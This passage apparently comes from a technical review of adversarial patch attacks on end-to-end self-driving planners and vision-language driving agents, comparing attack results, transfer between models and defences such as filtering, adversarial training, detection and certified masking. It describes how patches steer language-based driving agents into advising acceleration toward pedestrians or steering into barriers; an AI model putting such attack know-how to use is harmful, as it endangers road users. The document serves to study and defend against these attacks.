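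| Agent | What the network outputs | What can change the steering afterwards | Stopping attack | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Waypoints and control commands | PID controller and a GPS rule | Car stopped | Waypoints changed, steering did not |
| NEAT | Waypoints | PID controller and a GPS rule | Car stopped | Waypoints changed, steering did not |
| Rails | Control commands | Commands go directly to the car | Car stopped | Not tested |

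The stopping attacks worked on all three agents, and none completed its route. For TCP, the researchers also tried a patch of random noise and one optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting. The car drove past both and stopped only for the patch that allowed for lighting. Three repeated trials gave the same result. The random patch shows that an unfamiliar picture on the road wasn't enough to stop the car.

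The lighting result is weaker evidence about real streets than it seems, because the successful patch wasn't exposed to the simulator's full daylight, let alone real sun and shade. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches so much that Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on the patches in the simulator. They varied the colours slightly during optimisation to cover the remaining differences.

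In the steering attacks, the researchers tried to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and make it miss the right turn. Every patch failed at first, even though the predictions changed as intended. On the straight road, TCP's aim angle swung left, but the steering command didn't. At the turn, the patches made both TCP and NEAT predict a weaker right turn, but both cars still took the turn normally.

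One reason a wrong trajectory may not lead to a wrong manoeuvre is that the agent ignores the waypoints if they point too far away from the next GPS target, and steers towards the target instead. Suppose the limit is 20 degrees and the target is straight ahead. If a patch makes the waypoints point 30 degrees to the left, the agent steers straight on. An error of 10 degrees would be within the limit, but the car might drift slowly enough for the planner to correct it.

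Wong and colleagues confirmed the rule's role by switching it off. TCP then left its lane when it met the patch, but NEAT still turned right, a result they attributed to its PID controller. When they instead replaced the network's aim angle with a constant wrong value, both agents stayed in their lanes with the rules on and left them with the rules off. NEAT's controller can therefore carry out a steady wrong command, so the patch's effect on the waypoints was probably too weak or too brief to change the manoeuvre.

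The researchers calculated from the routes used in the competition that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town. Attacks might also fail in the remaining locations, because the controller or the planner's own corrections could prevent them. The figure applies to only one agent and one map. Earlier work had also found that the rules can cause driving errors when nobody is attacking the car.

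The GPS rule changes the car's direction but not its speed, so it didn't prevent the false stops. For the same reason, such a rule seems unlikely to protect against the DERAIL patches, which mostly caused collisions without making the car leave the road. A car that drives straight into the back of a van is still heading towards its next GPS target. Preventing such a collision would take a check on speed or distance, such as the safety filters researchers have proposed.

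Older results fit this explanation. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on simulated roads and let the attacked model's output control the car directly. The lines caused lane violations and crashes, most easily on right turns, while driving straight was comparatively robust. They argued that measuring prediction errors on fixed images misses the effect of the car's own motion.

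A large error in one component does not always affect the whole car. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite an earlier study in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time, but some of these attacks had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

A display that changes during the drive can overcome some of these corrections. Using a screen on a vehicle ahead, Sun and colleagues diverted TCP to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The car kept correcting towards its own route, and success fell from 13 of 13 routes with one junction to 10 of 13 with three. After the picture changed, TCP's steering moved in the intended direction only 79% of the time. Because the picture adapted to the car's response, these results don't show that one fixed image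 could divert TCP.

### Agents built on vision-language models

A vision-language driving agent describes the scene in words and recommends an action, which gives a patch another way to cause harm. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) compared three such agents in CARLA: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, the car drove at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing, with the patch on a bus shelter. In the other, it drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, with the patch on a billboard.

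The researchers tried small random variations of a patch, without using the models' gradients, and favoured those that brought the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence. At the crossing, the target sentence was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, and on the highway it was an instruction to turn right, towards the barrier.

An attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended the unsafe action. The table gives the attack success rates and the share of frames in which the model's description mentioned the pedestrian.

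| Agent | Unsafe advice without a patch | With the patch, crossing | With the patch, highway | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3%, 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7%, 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6%, 48.2% |

The patches led to fewer mentions of the pedestrian in all three agents' outputs, but that doesn't explain all the unsafe advice. With LeapVAD, the shares of frames with unsafe advice and with a mention of the pedestrian add up to 116.6%. If both shares cover the same frames, at least 16.6% of those frames must have had both a mention of the pedestrian and advice to accelerate. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a sentence stating that the crossing was empty would also count.

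The errors lasted long enough to affect a car that keeps replanning. The longest run of unsafe advice averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, with frames sampled half a second apart. A run of seven frames spans three seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres. Waiting for the next frame, or for several frames to agree, would often have given the same wrong answer.

The study doesn't show what the cars would then have done. Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they report recommendations, not collisions or lane departures. Their results don't include a stage where a controller or route rule can override a wrong recommendation, like the one that prevented wrong manoeuvres in TCP and NEAT. They also didn't test a random patch for comparison.

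The results don't support a ranking of the three designs. Their success rates, combined over both scenarios, ranged only from 73.5% to 76%, which is within the reported uncertainty. The paper suggests that the simple layer connecting OmniDrive's vision and language parts makes OmniDrive more robust, but elsewhere attributes OmniDrive's vulnerability to the same layer.

### Tests on physical vehicles

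All the results from CARLA and NAVSIM come from simulated driving, even where the camera images are real. Physical experiments have tested parts of the process separately. In Zhou and colleagues' billboard drives, a person steered the car. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar test where a person held a printed patch while a car approached at about 7 km/h. The researchers ran object detectors on the video, so the detectors' mistakes couldn't affect the car's motion.

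Sato and colleagues split the problem into two experiments. They first printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and placed them in front of OpenPilot's own camera. The patch changed the software's chosen steering angle from 0.9 degrees right to 24.5 degrees left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. Under 12 lighting conditions, the angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees left.

A further test used a full-sized Toyota Camry steered by OpenPilot, with false lane-detection results fed in through software instead of a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which is too late for most drivers to react.

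The false results came from an earlier simulation, so the real car's movements didn't affect them. The experiment shows that a sustained error in lane detection can cause a collision despite a production car's safety features, but not that a printed patch would sustain the error as the car moved.

| Physical test | Real pattern in front of a real camera | Attacked software steered the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
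| Zhou and colleagues, billboards | Yes | No |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, patch held by a person | Yes | No |
| Sato and colleagues, miniature road | Yes | No, the camera was on a tripod |
| Sato and colleagues, Camry | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, indoor model car | Yes, on a changing screen | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues, small research cars | Only when they projected false lane lines | Yes |

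The two tests with "yes" in both columns used small vehicles, and neither used a fixed printed patch. Nguyen and colleagues ran their cars at only 1 to 2 metres per second and inserted most of the attacks in software. None of these tests had an end-to-end planner drive a full-sized car past a printed universal patch.

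## What limits a patch: unknown models and defences

Bouzidi and colleagues had full access to the weights of every planner they made patches for, but companies usually keep their planners secret. An outside attacker would have to make the patch on a different model and hope it also works on the target. When it does, researchers say the attack transfers. Even an attacker with the right model may face defences, which can act on the camera images, the planner's training or the planned path.

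### Transfer between planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested transfer with universal perturbations rather than patches. For each planner, they computed one faint pattern covering the whole image and added it unchanged to the front-camera images of the other three. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, but give no figures for those pairs. Within the GTRS family, some of the damage carried over in five of the six pairs.

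| Pattern made for | Tested on | Driving score without and with the pattern | Collision rate without and with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86, 0.78 | 6.3%, 10.1% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84, 0.80 | 11.4%, 15.2% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87, 0.81 | 5.1%, 11.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84, 0.81 | 11.4%, 15.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense | 0.86, 0.84 | 6.3%, 7.6% |

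A pattern made for GTRS-Dense lowered that planner's score to 0.57, while one made for GTRS-DP lowered it about 30% as much. GTRS-DP's score fell to 0.09 with its own pattern, and the pattern made for GTRS-Dense lowered it only about 9% as much.

The collision rates are consistent with a test of 79 scenes, in which the borrowed patterns added between one and five collisions. The paper calls the effect statistically meaningful but reports no statistical test. It also concludes that patterns transfer better from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense than the other way round. The scores support this, but the borrowed patterns added more collisions on GTRS-DP (five) than on GTRS-Dense (three).

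The image encoder is the most likely reason for the partial transfer. All three GTRS planners use a VoVNet-99 encoder followed by the same bird's-eye-view module, while DiffusionDrive uses a ResNet-34. Sun and colleagues found something similar with patches shown on a screen. They made the patches on one version of the TCP agent and tested them on others that also had a ResNet-34 encoder but different later layers. The patches worked about as well as when the attacker knew the target's weights. Neither study isolates the encoder's effect, because the related models had other things in common. A cleaner test would be to replace the encoder in one planner and leave the rest unchanged.

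Image resolution may also affect transfer, but only if the planners receive images of different sizes, and the attack paper is inconsistent about this. Its section on transfer gives a panorama of 2,048 by 512 pixels for the GTRS planners and 1,024 by 256 for DiffusionDrive, while its description of the experiments gives the smaller size for all four planners. If the sizes do differ, a pattern that depends on narrow stripes could work on GTRS but fail on DiffusionDrive, because shrinking an image removes fine detail.

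Patches might transfer better than these faint patterns, because large shapes survive shrinking to either size. But some planners are barely affected even by patches that don't need to transfer. Patches made for GTRS-DP with full access to the model raised its collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

### Transfer between vision-language models

Attacks seem to transfer much more easily between driving agents built on vision-language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made a patch for each of three agents, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, then tested it on the other two in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how often (%) each agent recommended the unsafe action at a pedestrian crossing.

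| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The paper measures transfer by dividing a patch's success rate on a new agent by its success rate on the agent it was made for. It reports that patches kept 73% to 91% of their success, but one of the figures behind this range is wrong. The patch made for LeapVAD succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, a ratio of 101%, but the paper gives 85%. The highway results contain the same error.

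Fernandez and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to similar image encoders and argue that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it. The corrected figure weakens this explanation, because the strongest transfer is then from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, and OmniDrive is the agent most exposed to patches made for other agents.

Each figure comes from only five simulated runs. The study also reports no test with a random patch, so some of the apparent transfer may only show that any conspicuous picture on a bus shelter makes these agents give bad advice. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that pixel changes transferred between models whose inner workings the attacker couldn't see, although Dolphins, a driving-specific model, was more robust than general-purpose models.

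Running several models side by side is a weaker defence when attacks transfer well between them. Fernandez and colleagues combined the agents' predictions and found that attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time, although the reductions they list for the separate agents don't quite fit that range.

### Processing the camera images

Filtering the images is probably the easiest defence to add, since the planner stays the same. Bouzidi and colleagues tried three filters against their per-frame perturbations. Colour jitter shifts the colours at random, smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours, and Gaussian noise adds small random values. The table gives the drop in driving score, as a percentage of the score without an attack.

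| Filter | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 73.8 | 65.1 | 46.6 |
| Colour jitter | 45.9 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 47.5 |
| Smoothing | 33.0 | 72.7 | 62.8 | 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 41.2 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 50.9 |

Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, but the car still caused collisions in 27% of scenes, compared with 44% without the filter and 1% without an attack. On the GTRS planners, the best defence recovered 8 percentage points, and noise made GTRS-Dense drive worse than the attack alone did.

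Some of the remaining loss may come from the filters. The paper compares filtered, attacked images with unfiltered, unattacked ones, and doesn't report how well the planners drive on filtered images without an attack. Smoothing can also blur a distant pedestrian, so both the benefit and the harm of filtering are uncertain.

Smoothing should do much less against a patch than against small changes to individual pixels. Averaging cancels the change when two neighbouring pixels have shifted by +8 and −8, but it leaves the inside of a large black area black. Any patch that works also does so after the software has shrunk the picture, which averages pixels more strongly. Colour jitter might do more, because Bouzidi and colleagues didn't vary the colours when they optimised their patches. They didn't test any of the filters on patches.

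The perturbations were also computed without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it as a step between the image and the planner when computing the perturbation, and can average over its randomness if it is random. The results therefore probably overstate how much the filters would help against such an attacker.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the planner's weights. At each step, engineers compute a harmful change to the input, then adjust the weights so that the model copes with it:

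min over θ: average over scenes of [ max over δ: L(y, f(x + δ; θ)) ]

θ stands for the weights, and δ stays within a set limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, adapted the method to UniAD and a similar planner, VAD. Their version, MA²T, adds noise to the camera images and also to the data passing between the parts of the model. It chooses all the noise to raise the sum of the parts' losses, because noise aimed at each part's own loss can pull in different directions.

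MA²T also adjusts how much each part's loss counts. Let Rⱼ be the latest loss of part j divided by its previous loss, and N the number of parts. The weight Wⱼ changes according to

Wⱼ ← r·Wⱼ + (1 − r)·N·γⱼ/Σγ, with γⱼ = exp((Rⱼ − R̄)/σ)

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, and r sets how much of the old weight remains. A part that improves slowly gets more weight. This seems to matter less than the noise: switching it off raised UniAD's planning error under attack by only 0.08 metres.

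The next table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the human driver's. AutoAttack is a collection of strong attacks.

| Attack | UniAD, original | UniAD, after MA²T | VAD, original | VAD, after MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Projected gradient descent | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the training removed about half of the extra error the attacks caused, but made normal driving 0.2 metres less accurate. The VAD figures are hard to believe, since the trained model came closer to the human path under projected gradient descent than with no attack. Distance from the human path is also a poor measure of danger.

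The training takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight high-end graphics cards, and one pass through the data took a day for UniAD. They used three passes.

The attacks in the table used the trained model's own gradients, so the attacker knew its weights. Three other attacks were designed around the defence and add noise inside the model, as the training does. Against the strongest of these, MA²T cut UniAD's error by 3.49 metres (58%), to about 2.5 metres. This is a harsher test than a patch in one respect, because a patch can't add noise inside the model.

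The MA²T experiments also tested VAD and UniAD in CARLA with one fixed noise pattern added to the whole image. The attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After MA²T training, the score under attack was 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so the training recovered either about 80% of the loss or about 10%. Without this training, UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the attack.

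None of this training included patches. A planner trained to tolerate small changes across the whole image has not been trained on extreme colours in one small area. Engineers could train on patches instead, but they would have to keep making new ones as the planner's weights changed, which would take more computation.

### Detecting an attack

Sahu and colleagues built AD², a detector that raises an alarm when camera images look wrong. It compares the images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each camera's image with the one from a twentieth of a second earlier. It sorts the images into four classes: normal, blurred by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, distorted by electromagnetic interference, or digitally altered to contain ghost objects.

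AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in its training, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 frames a second, that upper limit would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The researchers suggest responses such as a safe halt, so false alarms could make the car stop unnecessarily.

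The detector was not trained on printed patches, which may not produce the inconsistencies it looks for. A poster on a van is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera that can see it and moves smoothly from one frame to the next. Attacks outside the training data may also escape for another reason. When the researchers looked for abnormal images without teaching the method what each attack looked like, only the blurred ones stood out, and only partly.

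Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AD². They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce. This difficulty doesn't apply to patches, which can have almost any colours. Other researchers have built detectors specifically for patches, but many need bounding boxes or class scores, which an end-to-end system may not provide.

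### Masks and certificates

Another approach is to cover parts of the image to hide the patch. PatchCleanser, a method for image classifiers, does this in two rounds. It places a blank mask in one position after another and runs the classifier on each masked picture. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If one mask gives a different label, it keeps that mask and adds a second one in every position. If the first mask already hides the whole patch, adding a second doesn't change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and change the label.

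If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, the picture is certified, which guarantees that no single patch up to a stated size can change the returned label, whatever the patch's position and colours. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It doesn't cover larger patches or more than one patch.

The main drawback is computing time. A mask of width M hides a patch of width w only if the patch's centre falls within a stretch of length M − w, so covering a picture of width L takes at least L/(M − w) masks in that direction, rounded up. With n masks in total, PatchCleanser may need to run the classifier about n² times. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a multiple of n by using one round in which k different masks hide any given patch. It reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's.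 On ImageNet photographs, it considers patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture, about the share that the DERAIL patches fill at close range.

However, the single round may leave a gap. If the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly k times, on the assumption that the patch is hidden in those k pictures. In principle, a patch could make a wrong label appear exactly k times among the other pictures. PatchCleanser's second round guards against this kind of case, so the one-round guarantee seems to need a further condition.

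A car also can't tell whether the picture it has just recorded is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a clean picture qualifies for a certificate of PatchCleanser's kind, a patched version whose label has changed never does, because some mask hides the patch and restores the old label, which then disagrees with the label of the unmasked picture. MRCert therefore looks for a mask under which the label stays the same whatever further masks it adds, a sign that this mask hides the only patch. This requires testing combinations of up to four masks. MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches, where an earlier method, PatchCURE, failed completely.

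Both certificates cover image classifiers, not trajectory planners. The same scheme could formally apply to a planner that picks from a fixed vocabulary, since it also returns one of a limited number of answers, but it would be slow. For an input of 1,024 by 256 pixels and a patch of 68 by 56, masks of 128 by 128 would need 18 × 4 = 72 positions. At DiffusionDrive's speed of 45 plans a second, running the planner on each position in turn would take 1.6 seconds for the first round alone, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres.

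Hiding part of a road scene can change the correct driving decision. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when a mask covers one ear, but a mask of that size would hide nearly all of a car 5 metres ahead, and a planner given that masked picture may reasonably drive on. Its outputs for the different masked pictures would then disagree, so the defence would give no certificate in the very scenes where a collision threatens.

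Covering only the patch would avoid this, if the software could find it. Random patches in the same place hardly changed the planners' collision rates, so blanking out exactly that area would probably do little harm. The defence wouldn't be guaranteed to work, because an attacker who knew about it could try to make the patch hard to find.

### Larger decision margins

Bouzidi and colleagues propose training the scoring head to leave larger margins, but they don't test the idea. One way to do it would be to add a penalty whenever a dangerous candidate scores too close to a safe one:

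max(0, M − (ℓ(safe) − ℓ(dangerous)))

M is the margin the engineers want. With M = 1, scores of 4.1 and 3.9 give a penalty of 0.8. The penalty should apply only between safe and dangerous candidates, because two good ways of passing a parked lorry can deserve equal scores.

A larger margin does not by itself make a planner harder to attack. If the network multiplies every score by ten, a margin of 0.2 becomes 2, but any change in the image also moves the scores ten times as far. The margin theorem depends on the ratio m/(2L), where m is the margin and L is the sensitivity of the scores to the image features, so training must also limit L. Bouzidi and colleagues expect this to reduce planning quality somewhat, which seems likely because a planner's scores need to change quickly when a pedestrian steps into the road.

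Learned safety scores have had mixed results so far. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already predict collisions for each candidate trajectory, yet per-frame perturbations still made both drive much worse. If a planner were trained for wider margins, an attacker with its weights could optimise against those margins too. But universal patches may be easier to stop, because they often fail against today's margins. Even a moderate increase might defeat many of the patches that now succeed.

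### A geometric check after the planner

A check based on fixed rules could reject a dangerous path after the planner has chosen it. For example, a car moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking strength a, needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 9.3 metres. If a stationary van is 9.5 metres ahead, the check would reject a path that keeps the same speed, and move on to the next candidate or brake. This is the kind of collision that the DERAIL patches mostly caused.

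Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding such a check and expect it to have little effect on planning quality, but they haven't tested it either. They note that the check needs reliable geometric information. If the positions of other vehicles come from the same cameras, a patch might mislead the check as well. Printed colours would be less likely to mislead a laser scanner, which measures distance directly. Giving the scanner's data to the network may not be enough, because patches harmed the published DiffusionDrive more than any other planner even though it receives such data.

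The closest evidence comes from two agents that Sahu and colleagues attacked in CARLA. When they added ghost objects to the images, the lowest driving score was 35 for Interfuser, which has a safety controller, and 1.1 for Transfuser, which doesn't. The agents also differ in other ways, so the controller may not explain the whole gap. When they blurred every frame, Interfuser's score fell to 1.5, so its controller gave almost no protection against a severe, continuous attack on the cameras. The controller also makes Interfuser too cautious when there is no attack.

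An attacker who knows about a geometric check has to mislead both the check and the planner, or cause harm that the check doesn't prevent. A distance check can't stop a patch from causing needless braking, just as the GPS rule in Wong and colleagues' tests didn't prevent false stops. An easy first experiment would be to score the DERAIL patches again with a check that uses NAVSIM's recorded vehicle positions, which are more accurate than a car's own measurements. Repeating the experiment with positions from the laser scanner would show how much of the protection depends on that accuracy.
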